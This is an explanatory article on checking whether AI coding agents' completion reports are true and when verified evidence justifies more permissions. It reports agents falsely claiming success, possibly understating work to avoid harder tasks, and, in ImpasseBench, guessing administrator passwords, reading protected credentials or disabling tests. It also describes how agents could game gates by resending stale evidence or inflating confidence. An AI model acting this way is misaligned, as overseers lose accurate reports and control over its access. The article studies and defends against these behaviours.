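A judge with a separate context can catch false reports even when it sees the same evidence as the agent. In an analysis of 23 robot tasks, *RUIBench* gave a fresh judge only the final images that the agents had already received. The judge recognised 70.2% of the false completion claims from agents run in Claude Code and 80.9% of those from Codex. In these cases, the agents had claimed success despite seeing images that showed they had failed. The judge missed the rest, and neither it nor the agents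 could check an object that was hidden in the images.

Shi and DiFranzo count a checker as independent only if it is separate from the part of the system that acted or uses meaningfully different evidence. Calling the same model again doesn't automatically qualify. A different model may rely on the same incomplete record, and a human reviewer may read only a summary that the agent wrote. Shi and DiFranzo found clear descriptions of an independent checker in 4 of 63 public papers and documents about agents, and partial descriptions in 36. One person did the main coding and the sample was not representative, so these counts describe only what those documents disclose and don't measure how many systems have such a checker.

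They would have every operator state who or what does the checking, what evidence it receives, how that evidence differs from the agent's, and what happens when the check fails. The last item is easy to forget. Even an independent PDF check doesn't protect customers if pull request 212 can merge before the check finishes.

### Roles from remote attestation

Security engineers faced a similar problem with computers that report on their own condition. A company may want to admit a laptop to its network only if the laptop runs approved software, but a compromised laptop could send a false report. In *RFC 9334*, which the IETF published in January 2023, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues set out an architecture for checking such reports, which they call remote attestation. The document is informational, not a standard.

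| Role or message | In the laptop case | In the merge example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester, which produces evidence about itself | The laptop | The agent, its harness and the machine they run on |
| Evidence | Signed measurements of the laptop's software | The action trace and the commit |
| Verifier, which appraises the evidence | A service that knows the approved versions | The checker |
| Attestation result | The service's signed verdict | The status attestation |
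| Relying party, which acts on the result | The network equipment that admits the laptop | The permission gate |

The terms can be confusing because the "attester" is the party being examined, while a status attestation comes from the verifier's side. The roles don't guarantee independence, since Birkholz and colleagues allow one party to hold several. An agent that produced the evidence, judged it and then merged its own code would fill all three roles.

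The architecture separates the part of the attester that takes measurements from the part being measured. The measured part must not be able to tamper with the measuring part. For an agent, this means that it must not have access to the logging software or its signing key.

Results can reach the relying party in two ways. Under the passport model, the attester presents the verifier's result to the relying party. Under the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to the verifier, which returns the result. The background-check model is safer for a permission gate because an agent that carried its own results could leave out the bad ones.

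The gate still has to make its own decision. *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols* (Bu, 2026), an IETF draft and not an agreed standard, forbids silently converting an indeterminate result into permission or refusal. A written rule has to specify what follows from such a result. If the check can't settle the PDF claim, the company might hold the merge and ask a colleague to look, without recording a false claim against the agent. Bu also requires evidence that a verifier rejects a bad case, since accepting good ones proves little. The company could test its PDF check by giving it an invoice with a wrong date.

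*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) compares an agent's signed action record to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew, in which "the witness is also the suspect". A protected chip that measures the software as it loads would be more like a sealed flight recorder. It could strengthen one part of the evidence by showing whether the machine was running the approved model.

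Sokolov tested the idea with a software simulation of such a chip. The checker accepted a good measurement, flagged a changed stand-in for the model and recognised an old measurement that had been resent. It also rejected a forged outcome attached to a genuine measurement. The test used no real chip or agent, so it shows that the procedure works, not that any hardware is secure. Even with real hardware, the measurement would show which model worked on the invoices but not whether the dates are right.

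### Delayed effects and stale checks

Some effects take time, so if an agent deploys a fix and reports success at once, a check a second later may find the old version still running. Waiting indefinitely isn't practical, so the success condition needs a deadline. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* describes a checker that watches the state until the deadline. If a retry succeeds after the deadline, the checker accepts the completion but records that the deadline was missed. If the time or the permitted attempts run out, the task ends as unverified. Watching until the deadline produced no false completions in the 56 trials, but that result was guaranteed because the study used the same method to determine which completions were real.

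A check can also miss work that is about to start. Gao reconstructed a case from Neon, a database system, in which a background task checked that the system was open, then paused before registering its work. During that pause, the shutdown process correctly found the system closed and no work outstanding, so it finished. The task then started deleting files. The fix was to register the task before it checked whether the system was open.

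Other checks are correct when they run but go out of date later. The colleague's note about the PDF expires if the agent then pushes another edit, much as claims expire in Assay. The gate should therefore compare the commit in the note with the one in the pull request. Code that works alone may also fail when combined with other programmers' changes, so the company needs to test the combined version too.

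Birkholz and colleagues describe three ways to judge how fresh evidence is. The attester can add a signed time from a trustworthy clock. The verifier can send an unpredictable number, called a nonce, which the attester must include in its signed evidence. A separate service can also regularly issue identifiers that mark the current period. A nonce proves that the signing happened after the request, but the measurement itself may be older. For example, an agent could sign a report today that contains yesterday's test result.

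*A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) reports a weakness in how an open-source verifier handled nonces, which are meant to show that a result is fresh. No method can guarantee that a result is still current, because the state can change immediately after the check. The operator must decide how old a result may be, and a merge that affects customers justifies a shorter limit than a draft.

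### The cost of checking every claim

The reports in the FaithDetector test contained nearly six scored claims each. If the invoice company's agent opened 20 pull requests a day and a person spent five minutes on each claim, checking them all would take more than nine hours a day, so the company would save no time by dropping the approval step.

Yang and colleagues recommend checking claims routinely, not only when someone becomes suspicious, and basing the depth of each check on what the reader will do with the claim. A comparison may still be usable if the agent miscounts files, but customers could receive software without a fix if the agent wrongly reports that the fix is in a pull request.

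At the invoice company, a program can easily check every commit, test result and pull request number against GitHub's records. A model can then read every trace and flag claims for a person to inspect. People can spend their time on the claims that determine whether a merge is safe, such as the date in the PDF. They can also check a random sample of the claims the model accepted, because any false ones would count towards the agent's promotion.

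The state check for the PDF also takes less effort per use the more often it runs. Writing a program that builds an invoice and reads its date may take an afternoon, but it can then run on every later change to the invoice code. For a task that the agent will do only once, writing a check may take more work than having a colleague look at the result.

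## Honest uncertainty and underclaiming

In the merge example, a careful agent would have reported that it changed the PDF export but had not confirmed the date in a finished PDF. Suppose a colleague then opens the PDF and finds the right date. A checker who looks only at the outcome would call the report an underclaim, but the agent may have reported exactly what it knew.

### Four explanations for "not confirmed"

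| Explanation | In the invoice task | Evidence that points to it | Underclaim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the result | The agent has no permission to build a PDF | The permissions in force, or a refused request in the trace | No |
| Result not yet available | GitHub's full test run finishes 15 minutes after the report | The times of the report and the result | No |
| Habitual hedging | The agent opened the PDF, saw the right date and still wrote "not confirmed" | The deciding evidence in the trace, and the same wording in other tasks whatever the evidence | Yes |
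| Deliberate understatement | The same, but the agent is holding back, for instance to avoid harder work | Reports that become more modest when success has unwelcome consequences | Yes |

An agent that reports uncertainty because it lacks access, or because the result doesn't exist yet, is being honest. It isn't underclaiming, because its evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. The operator can usually confirm either explanation from existing records.

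An agent may also report "not confirmed" because it didn't open the PDF, even though it could have. The report is still true, but the work is incomplete. The operator can credit the report and send the task back, as with the agents in OverclaimBench that admitted they hadn't read some files.

Habitual hedging and deliberate understatement are much harder to tell apart, because both can leave the same evidence. To separate them, the operator would need to vary the consequences of success, for example by giving the agent matched tasks and saying in half the instructions that a confirmed success leads to harder assignments. If the agent underreports success more often in that half, habit alone doesn't explain the difference. If it doesn't, the result is weaker evidence, since the agent may have recognised the test. None of the studies below made this comparison, so they don't estimate how often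 agents deliberately understate their work.

Telling honest uncertainty from underclaiming depends on judging a report by the evidence the agent had when it wrote it. Suppose the agent's evidence makes it 80% likely that its PDF is correct. If it honestly reports "not confirmed" in five such tasks, about four will have succeeded. A checker who compares reports only with outcomes would record those four as underclaims, even though the agent made no mistake in its reporting.

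The recorded outcome may itself be wrong. The Django repair described earlier passed every official test Gao selected but left the flush command broken. If the agent had reported this, a benchmark based on those tests would have recorded an underclaim. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the reverse problem in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. An agent that solves one of these tasks and confidently says so looks overconfident because the answer key is wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues excluded those tasks, the agents' confidence matched their results noticeably better.

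### When an inference is enough

A checker can also cause underclaims by demanding too much evidence. For example, FaithDetector flagged a claim that "npm install", which downloads the packages a JavaScript project needs, had created package-lock.json, a file that lists the exact version of each package. The human annotators accepted the claim. Yang and colleagues report that the file was missing beforehand and that the installation then succeeded in the same folder.

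The annotators' reading seems right. The records established the conditions under which npm normally writes the file. The inference could still fail, because a setting can stop npm from writing it, but a report that listed every such possibility would be useless. The plugin that hung in the real program is different, because its test left out the part most likely to cause trouble.

FaithDetector raised few false alarms overall, but this one would matter if it happened often. If the permission gate counted every flagged claim against the agent, and the operator adjusted the agent's instructions to improve its score, the agent would start marking ordinary consequences of its commands as unconfirmed, and people would spend time confirming them. If the file is important, the operator can add a command that lists the folder, which takes a second.

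### How often agents report too little

The most direct count comes from simulated robots. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents three attempts at each of 25 tasks for a two-armed robot, such as stacking objects or passing one from hand to hand. Each agent writes programs that move the arms, looks at camera images and finally declares success or failure. A hidden program checks the outcome, and the agent never sees the result. The table covers the three agents with the highest success rates.

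| | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | Claude Opus 5 in the researchers' harness | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 55 | 37 | 34 |
| Agent reported success | 54 | 36 | 30 |
| Agent reported failure (underclaim) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent made no claim | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Failed attempts | 20 | 38 | 41 |
| Agent reported failure | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Agent reported success (overclaim) | 3 | 13 | 11 |
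| Agent made no claim | 3 | 11 | 18 |

Together, the three agents underclaimed in 2 of 126 successful attempts and overclaimed in 27 of 99 failed ones. Their reports of failure were right 40 times out of 42, and their reports of success were right 120 times out of 147. An operator would have had much more reason to check their reports of success than their reports of failure.

The attempts without a claim all ended because the agent ran out of time or tool calls. Lyu and colleagues count them separately because nobody knows what the agent would have reported. Counting a missing claim as underclaiming would have raised the total from 2 to 6. It would have distorted the results even more for Claude Sonnet 5, which made no claim in 70 of its 75 attempts and hit a limit in 69 of them.

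These are underclaims in the loose sense, because the agent had to report either success or failure, even when it was only 60% sure. The counts also come from one simulated robot with one fixed scene per task.

Agents more often succeeded without reporting it in VIGIL, a test in which they move through simulated houses. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 20 models on 1,000 episodes each. An agent might have to find a lamp and turn it on. It sees only what a camera at its position would show, gets no message about whether an action worked, and must end with a report. VIGIL gives one score for reaching the goal and another for both reaching it and reporting it correctly.

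Two of the models reached the goal about equally often, Doubao-Seed-1.8 in 40.4% of episodes and InternVL3.5-38B in 39.9%. Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the goal and correctly reported it in 37.1% of all episodes, but InternVL3.5-38B did so in only 17.4%. In 201 of the 399 episodes in which InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal, it carried on, mostly walking around the house, until its steps ran out. When agents reported correctly, they did so an average of 0.9 to 1.9 steps after reaching the goal, so the step limit was not simply cutting off slow reports in those 201 episodes.

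The researchers also tried telling the agents when an object was too far away or a path was blocked. InternVL3.5-38B then ran into obstacles less often, but its rate of correctly reported successes rose by only 1.5 percentage points. The added signals didn't indicate whether the lamp was on, so the experiment doesn't show what the agent would have reported if it had been told. Chen, Fang and colleagues say that VIGIL cannot identify the internal cause of a missing report. Other models in the same test had the opposite problem. Claude Sonnet 4 ended 69.9% of its episodes with a false report, and GPT-5.4 ended 54.0% that way.

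*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that when something blocks their work, coding agents mostly keep trying for too long. If they hedged too readily, they would give up early instead. The paper's benchmark, ImpasseBench, takes 102 software repairs that an agent can complete and adds one of twelve obstacles to each. In one example, the agent can't edit the source code because an administrator's account owns the folder. For each obstacle, the researchers wrote down in advance what evidence establishes that the agent needs outside help. In this example, the agent must have an edit refused, then either check who owns the folder or try to change its permissions and be refused.

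Eight models produced 19,371 runs. When obstacles required outside help, the agents had enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, after an average of about 7.5 steps. They then made another 38.9 tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs continued to the 80-step limit. The agents could have stopped at any time by ending the task with "verified=false". They stopped before they had enough evidence in only 1.34% of runs.

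Chen, Zhao and colleagues call this delay the evidence-action gap. It led some agents to guess administrator passwords, try to read protected credentials or disable tests. Every such request the researchers detected in response to these obstacles came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents can be too doubtful when forecasting. *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) describes an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 that estimated the probability that more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. The primary had drawn 1.1 million voters, and the agent calculated that the usual ratio of general-election to primary turnout implied 1.34 million. It then called the ratio "unstable across cycles" and put the probability at 25%, but more than 2 million people voted.

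This looks like hedging by habit, because the agent's own calculation supported the opposite conclusion. Still, its estimate was only slightly above the threshold and its objection to the ratio was reasonable, so a figure near 50% was also defensible. Schwarz gives two similar cases, in which the agent assigned 8% and 10% to events that later happened. In a fourth case, the agent was overconfident instead, giving 85% to a fall in the Argentine peso that did not happen.

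The cases come from a company blog post based on a review of 130 of the agent's worst forecasts, so they can't show how common the problem is. Schwarz suggests that training against overconfidence may have caused the problem, but did not test this.

There is much less evidence on underclaiming than on overclaiming. It consists mainly of two cases with robots, silent endings in simulated houses, and a few forecasts chosen because they went wrong. For overclaiming, there are several benchmarks, hundreds of claims from real sessions and, as Smyth and colleagues note, checks by AI developers themselves.

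Tests that aim to reduce overclaiming often can't detect underclaiming. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 requests, each with a record of a tool failure, such as a missing attachment. Under ordinary instructions, 22.8% of responses claimed a success that had not happened. An instruction to be open about failures reduced this to 9.3%. Requiring four fields, for status, evidence, limitation and next action, reduced it to 0.8%, while the share of useful responses rose from 74.9% to 98.8%.

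This supports the use of structured reports, although the researchers changed the wording and the format together, so they can't tell which helped. But a tool had failed in all 100 tasks. An agent that always reported being blocked would have made no false claims of success, and the test could not have shown that it also reported being blocked when its tools worked. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this gap. An operator who copies the method should include tasks where the tools work and count how often the agent fails to report a success it had evidence for.

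### Whether stated confidence helps

An agent can state a probability instead of choosing between "done" and "unsure". This helps the operator only if the probabilities are informative. An agent is *calibrated* if its claims are true as often as its stated confidence implies. For example, 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence should be true. *Discrimination* is its ability to give higher confidence to tasks it solved than to tasks it failed.

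Calibrated confidence is of little use to a checker if it doesn't discriminate between successes and failures. An agent that solves 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence on each one is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone decide which tasks to check.

Rabanser and colleagues measured calibration and discrimination in 15 agents. After each task, they showed the agent its full history and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, a set of research questions that require browsing and reading files, where it had worsened in some of the newest models.

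Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes discrimination and calibration scores for 15 agents. Discrimination is the chance that a random solved task received higher confidence than a random failed one, so guessing would score 0.5. The agents score between 0.54 and 0.75. The most accurate agent solves 80.0% of its tasks and scores 0.80 for calibration, where 1 is perfect. But it scores only 0.54 for discrimination, so its confidence is almost no help in identifying which tasks it failed.

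By contrast, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents' stated confidence was consistently higher than their success rate with all three methods tested, but that the scores were still useful for ranking. The paper suggests that agents tend to justify actions they have already committed to. An operator therefore can't assume that an agent's confidence scores match its success rate or are useful for ranking, and has to compare them with checked results from the company's own tasks.

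### When "done" is the right report

How sure an agent should be before it reports "done" depends on the cost of being wrong. Suppose an extra check costs the company 1 unit and a false "done" costs 10, because customers receive wrong invoices. Let *p* be the probability, on the agent's evidence, that the work is complete. If the agent reports "done", nobody checks, and the expected cost is 10(1 − *p*). If it reports "unsure", somebody checks, at a cost of 1. "Done" is the better report only when

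10(1 − *p*) < 1, or *p* > 0.9.

If a false "done" carried a penalty of 100, the agent would need to be more than 99% sure. The calculation assumes that the check is always accurate and that correcting a fault found in time adds no penalty.

If the agent is 85% sure it succeeded on each of 100 tasks, reporting "unsure" every time costs 100 units in checks. Reporting "done" every time leads to about 15 false claims and costs 150 units. "Unsure" is better for the company, but about 85 of the tasks will have succeeded, so a benchmark that used the loose definition would record about 85 underclaims.

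A badly designed gate rewards an agent for reporting "done" even when it is unsure. Suppose the gate awards 1 point for a true "done" and nothing for a false "done" or an "unsure". If the probability that the task is done is *p*, reporting "done" earns *p* points on average and "unsure" earns none, so claiming success is never worse, even at 5% confidence. Penalising a false "done" doesn't solve this if "unsure" receives the same penalty. If both lose 9 points, claiming success still gives the agent a chance of avoiding the loss.

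The gate has to score "unsure" separately. With 1 point for a true "done", 0 for "unsure" and −9 for a false "done", the expected score for "done" is

*p* − 9(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 9,

which is positive only when *p* is above 0.9. The agent's interest then matches the company's. The results of Zhu and colleagues suggest that leaving no room for doubt is risky in practice. In tasks whose prompts forced a choice, three models falsely claimed success in 85.0% of responses under ordinary instructions, while the rate was close to zero in tasks with neutral prompts. The two groups contained different tasks, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

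With stated probabilities, the operator can use the Brier score, which *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes as strictly proper. This means that an agent gets its best expected score only by stating the probability it actually believes. If *c* is the stated confidence and *Y* is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, the penalty for one claim is (*c* − *Y*)². The Brier score is the average penalty, so lower is better. When the true probability is *p*, the expected penalty is

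*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The agent's report doesn't affect the last term, and the squared difference is zero only when *c* equals *p*. The table shows the penalties for an agent that is 80% sure.

| Stated confidence | Penalty if true | Penalty if false | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

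The score also penalises habitual hedging. An agent that states 60% confidence in claims that are true 95% of the time has an expected penalty of 0.17, compared with about 0.05 if it stated 95%.

The operator, not the agent, then applies the 90% threshold to decide which claims to check. No reward should depend on crossing the threshold. If the gate counted only claims stated with more than 90% confidence towards promotion, an agent that was 85% sure could get its claim counted by stating 91%, and its expected Brier penalty would rise by only 0.0036. The gate therefore counts confirmed claims at any stated confidence. The operator also has to choose the tasks, because an agent could improve its score by taking only easy ones.

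The scoring rule matters when the operator uses the gate's scores to choose between models, rewrite instructions or train a model further. It doesn't change a deployed model by itself, because most agents don't learn from the scores.

### Training models to admit failure

When training rewards only solved tasks, whether a model admits failure is largely a matter of chance. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) gave small models an arithmetic puzzle that required combining four numbers to reach a target. The models had first learned from examples to admit when an attempt failed. Further training then rewarded correct solutions and ignored admissions.

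The researchers repeated this training 20 times with the same model and procedure. The resulting models solved between 34.0% and 49.0% of the puzzles but admitted between 25.7% and 90.3% of their failures. Admission rates varied 3.9 times as much as solve rates.

Tiny differences were enough to produce very different admission rates. In one test, the researchers changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects rounding but not the mathematics. Admission rates across six versions ranged from 18.6% to 84.8%. In another, they continued training a model from the same halfway point ten times, each with a different random sample. The final rates ranged from 11.2% to 88.0%, though this was the widest spread in eight such tests.

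When training did not determine when the model should say "Thanks for the question", its use of the phrase varied as widely as its admissions did. When a marker in the prompt determined the phrase's use, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training.

Feng and colleagues made admissions much more consistent by penalising a model when its failed answers drifted from its earlier behaviour. The smallest models then solved fewer puzzles, but the solve rate rose slightly among models with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

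These results come from small models and simple puzzles, and may not hold for the large models that run coding agents. They still give an operator reason to test reporting again after every model update, because a new version may complete as many tasks as the old one but admit failure less reliably.

Another approach is to reward admissions. Feng and colleagues cite work by Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) on an explicitly rewarded channel for such reports, which OpenAI calls confessions. In principle, rewarding accurate reports regardless of the task's outcome removes the reason to hide a failure. The training would also need to penalise false admissions, or a model could learn to confess to failures that never happened.

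### Handling an unconfirmed claim

The operator needs a routine for unconfirmed claims that neither punishes honest doubt nor treats unfinished checks as complete.

1. **Record the reason for the doubt before anyone knows the outcome.** A short list of reasons is enough: no access, result pending, check not attempted, or mixed evidence. The agent should also state what it has finished and what it has tested. In ImpasseBench, agents' requests for help fully described the obstacle 99.7% of the time, but 35.7% left the agent's own progress or testing partly unclear.
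2. **Grant read access or wait.** If the agent couldn't open the PDF, the company can let it view finished invoices without letting it change them. If GitHub's tests are still running, the claim stays open until a fixed deadline.
3. **Run the missing check.** Someone other than the agent builds the invoice and reads the date. The merge waits for the result.
4. **Leave the case out of the misreporting count.** If the agent's evidence left the matter open, its report was accurate whether the PDF turns out to be right or wrong. A right date counts as completed work, and a wrong one as a fault in the work. If no check is possible, the verdict stays undecidable.
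5. **Track how often the doubt was warranted.** For each reason, the operator compares the number of unconfirmed claims with the number of problems that checks found.

With the costs above, checking doubtful claims is worthwhile if more than one in ten is wrong. Suppose checks on 40 unconfirmed claims cost 40 units and find 6 faults that would have cost 60, so the agent's doubt saved the company 20 units. If the checks had found only 1 fault, the agent might be hedging too much, or it might lack access to something it needs. The low count could also be chance, because an agent whose doubts are warranted 10% of the time would show at most one fault in 40 checks about 8% of the time.

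Yang and colleagues suggest a test of how reports are scored, which an operator could apply to the gate. The operator would write three reports about the same finished work: one that overstates it, one that describes it accurately and one that hedges too much. The gate should give all three the same credit for the work and give the accurate report the best score for reporting.

### Could agents hide behind "unsure"?

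If an agent isn't penalized for expressing doubt, it could mark everything "not confirmed" and leave the checking to people. A little evidence suggests that offering a way to ask for help makes some agents give up too soon. Chen, Zhao and colleagues gave agents in ImpasseBench a tool for requesting human help and told them to use it for problems they couldn't fix. In ten runs, agents used it when the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. All ten handed over empty repairs. Nine of these runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

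Removing the exit would have prevented a few early surrenders, but it would also have given up much larger benefits. When an obstacle did require help, the share of runs that reached the step limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7% with the exit, and the share with unsafe requests after the agent had enough evidence fell from 3.89% to 0.68%.

A permission gate already limits what an agent can gain by constantly expressing doubt, because only confirmed claims count towards promotion. An agent that never claimed anything would keep its present permissions indefinitely. But people would still have to do its checking, so the operator also needs to limit how often the agent can abstain.

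A limit on all "unsure" reports would be a mistake, because an agent that reached it would have to claim success or failure regardless of its evidence. The limit should cover only doubts that the agent could have resolved with the tools and time it had. For example, if an agent reports "check not attempted" when it could have built a PDF, the task should go back to it. For a temporary fault, the rule might require two retries before the agent asks for help. Reports that are unsure because of missing access or pending results shouldn't count towards the limit.

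Spot checks can reveal agents that misuse the permitted reasons. The operator picks a random sample of "unsure" reports and has someone read the traces. If the trace shows that the agent had already opened the PDF and seen the right date, the report was an underclaim and the operator should count it as misreporting. If the operator inspects one report in five, an agent that falsely reports "unsure" ten times has an 89% chance of having at least one of those reports inspected.

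These measures work best against laziness and habit. An agent that understates its abilities to avoid harder assignments loses nothing when it isn't given more permissions, and it may never collect the evidence that would expose the underclaim. The operator could test for this by giving the same task to another copy of the model, with instructions that attach no consequences to success. If that copy repeatedly succeeds where the agent kept reporting doubt, the operator has good reason to read the agent's traces more closely.

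## How much verified evidence justifies more permissions

Once a checker has given its verdicts, the engineering manager still has to decide how many confirmed cases are enough and how many false claims are too many. It is safer to write the rule down before any results come in. For the merge example, it might read:

> The agent may merge changes to the invoice code without approval once the engineering manager has authorised this in writing and independent checkers have examined 299 proposed merges of that kind. The checkers must have found no false claims about testing or delivery, and at most five changes that needed a correction, repair or reversal within 14 days.

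### The parts of a promotion rule

Verified evidence about one class of action justifies more permissions only for that class. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends widening authority for one class at a time and keeping a separate record for each. Restarting a service is usually easy to undo, while replacing a shared password can lock people out of the tools they would need to repair the damage. Hundreds of clean restarts are therefore no evidence that an agent can replace passwords safely. Similarly, a good record on invoice code doesn't justify letting an agent merge payment code.

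The company can collect cases before it removes the approval step. The agent marks each pull request it would have merged, and a person still decides whether to merge it. Each marked request counts as one case, whatever the person decides.

False claims and task failures need separate limits. An agent could repair every invoice and still invent test results, and a combined score would let good results on one measure offset bad results on the other. The company can base the failure limit on its own history. If 3.5% of the changes that people approve later need repair, five failures in 299 cases would be good evidence that the agent does no worse. Failures often appear late, so Jarmak would link each outcome to the original decision. A merge that causes a breakdown a week later would still count as a failure.

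Approvals are easier to count than checked claims, because GitHub already records them. Jarmak defines three rates, each for a single class of action:

approval rate = approved proposals / reviewed proposals

unmodified approval rate = proposals approved without human change / reviewed proposals

modification rate = proposals changed by a human / reviewed proposals

Suppose reviewers see 100 proposed merges, approve 66 unchanged, approve 30 after editing them and reject 4. The approval rate is 96%, but an agent merging without review would also have merged the original versions of the 34 that reviewers edited or rejected. Some edits matter much more than others, so the record should show what the reviewers edited.

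Jarmak cites an article by Bala Priya C (2026) that proposes promoting an agent when reviewers approve about 95% of its proposals unmodified. The article has no measurements to support that figure. An unmodified approval shows only that the reviewer didn't object. If unmodified approvals and reversals both rise, reviewers may have stopped looking closely, and Jarmak counts that pattern against promotion.

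Finally, a named person authorises the change. Jarmak suggests testing whether reviewers understand the agent's work by asking them, before they see the answers, which systems an action will affect, where the evidence for it is and how to undo it. The person who answers for the decision also needs the power to reverse it. If the manager can't restore the approval requirement in GitHub, someone who can should authorise the change instead.

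### Published designs

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives the most explicit formula. The agent it describes has a separate state for each skill. It begins by observing people at work, then writes drafts that a person reviews in full. In the next state, its outputs take effect only after approval. The company's agent is now in this state for merging. In the last state, the agent acts alone while software monitors it.

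To decide on promotion, the operator groups the agent's outputs into windows of *N* consecutive outputs. The correction rate ρ(W) is the share of outputs in window W that a person had to correct. The agent moves up a state after window *t* only if

ρ(Wₜ) < ρ(Wₜ₋₃), ρ(Wₜ) ≤ τ and H = 1,

where τ is the highest acceptable correction rate and H is 1 if a person has authorised the promotion. If the operator has a validated way of scoring quality, a set proportion of the outputs must also reach a minimum score.

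The first condition requires improvement over the window three places earlier. Taken literally, it would keep an agent that never needed correction from gaining permissions, because its correction rate could not fall below zero. An operator could fix this by accepting a rate of zero in both windows. Window size also matters because an agent with one correction in 50 outputs has a measured rate of 2%, but an agent with a true rate of about 9% could produce the same record by chance.

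A low correction rate can also mean that the reviewer has stopped checking. Weber and Taneja therefore recommend monitoring the reviewers and planting occasional errors to see whether they notice.

In Soei, Khan and Kumar K S propose five levels for coding agents, which an agent earns separately for each kind of task.

| Level | What the agent may do | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Propose code | None |
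| L1 | Edit files with a person's approval | A record of which edits took effect, and a report of how often work ends unchecked |
| L2 | Edit and hand back work without approval of each step | Every claim verified or flagged, unchecked work below a target, no leaked secrets |
| L3 | Run sessions and helper agents that build on each other's work | Exact file versions tracked through every hand-over, and at least 95% of completion claims verified on a set of test tasks |
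| L4 | Merge and deploy within a policy | A signed attestation for each product, success confirmed by an independent test, a log that can be replayed, and automatic withdrawal of the level if results worsen |

Merging without approval belongs to L4, so the company would need the strictest evidence. The agents that Khan and Kumar K S observed fell far short of that standard. They marked 322 to-do items complete after editing files, but only 136 (42.2%) had any check between the edit and the completion mark. The prototype doesn't record whether a check passed, so it counts a failed test as proof. It would have to record results before anyone could use it to grant L2 or higher.

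An outside body could also set the limit. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes autonomy certificates, each of which fixes the highest level at which one agent may work in one environment. The developer submits the agent with an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent stays at or below a given level. The outside body then runs private tests before issuing the certificate. A new model, tool or environment requires a renewal.

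The five levels describe the user's role, from operating the agent at level 1 to only observing it at level 5. At level 4 the user still approves important actions, whereas Soei's L4 lets the agent merge alone, so a level number is ambiguous without the name of its scheme.

Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level by testing it first without help, then adding more human involvement in each round until it reaches a set success rate. This measures how much help the agent needs but doesn't test whether its reports are true, so the company would still need its own count of false claims.

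*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a Trust Certificate based on simulated tasks. An agent that passes at least 95% of them is approved for use, one that passes 80% to 95% needs a person's approval, and one that passes fewer is blocked. Agents with more autonomy face more tasks and a higher pass mark.

These thresholds don't account for uncertainty in the score. In the pilot, each test set had 30 scenarios. An agent that passed 29 of them would be approved, but its true failure rate could be as high as 15%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of its future work.

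| Design | Who or what allows promotion | What ends the permission | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Apprentice | The formula and a person | Too many corrections, or unfamiliar inputs | The quality of written output, on 40 to 60 prompts per condition |
| Soei levels | Meeting the targets for the level | A measure passing its limit | Logging and measurement on 45 past sessions |
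| Jarmak's action classes | The team, one step at a time | A changed agent reopens the question | Nothing; the protocol rests on one practitioner's article and one study of developers |
| Autonomy certificate | An outside body | A change to the agent or its environment | Nothing |
| Trust Certificate | The pass rate, plus a person for middling scores | Expiry, or a change to the code, model or rules | Writing test scenarios, which covered 48.3% of a list of legal requirements; a certificate would need 95% |

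None of this testing shows whether a rule gives more permissions to reliable agents and withholds them from unreliable ones, but the operator can still work out what a given number of cases would establish.

### What a clean record establishes

Let *p* be the share of cases in which the agent makes a false claim. If the cases are independent and the checker is perfect, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

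(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Ten clean merges give a bound of 26%, so an agent that lies about one merge in four could plausibly produce them. Fifty-nine clean merges lower the bound to 5%, and 299 lower it to 1%.

The bound means that an agent with a rate of 1% or more would produce such a clean record at most 5% of the time, which is not the same as a 95% chance that the agent's rate is below 1%.

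The number of cases matters just as much when reviewers have changed or rejected some proposals. Jarmak points out that nine unmodified approvals out of ten and ninety out of a hundred are both 90%. But the upper bound on the share of proposals that reviewers would change or reject is 39% with ten cases and 16% with a hundred.

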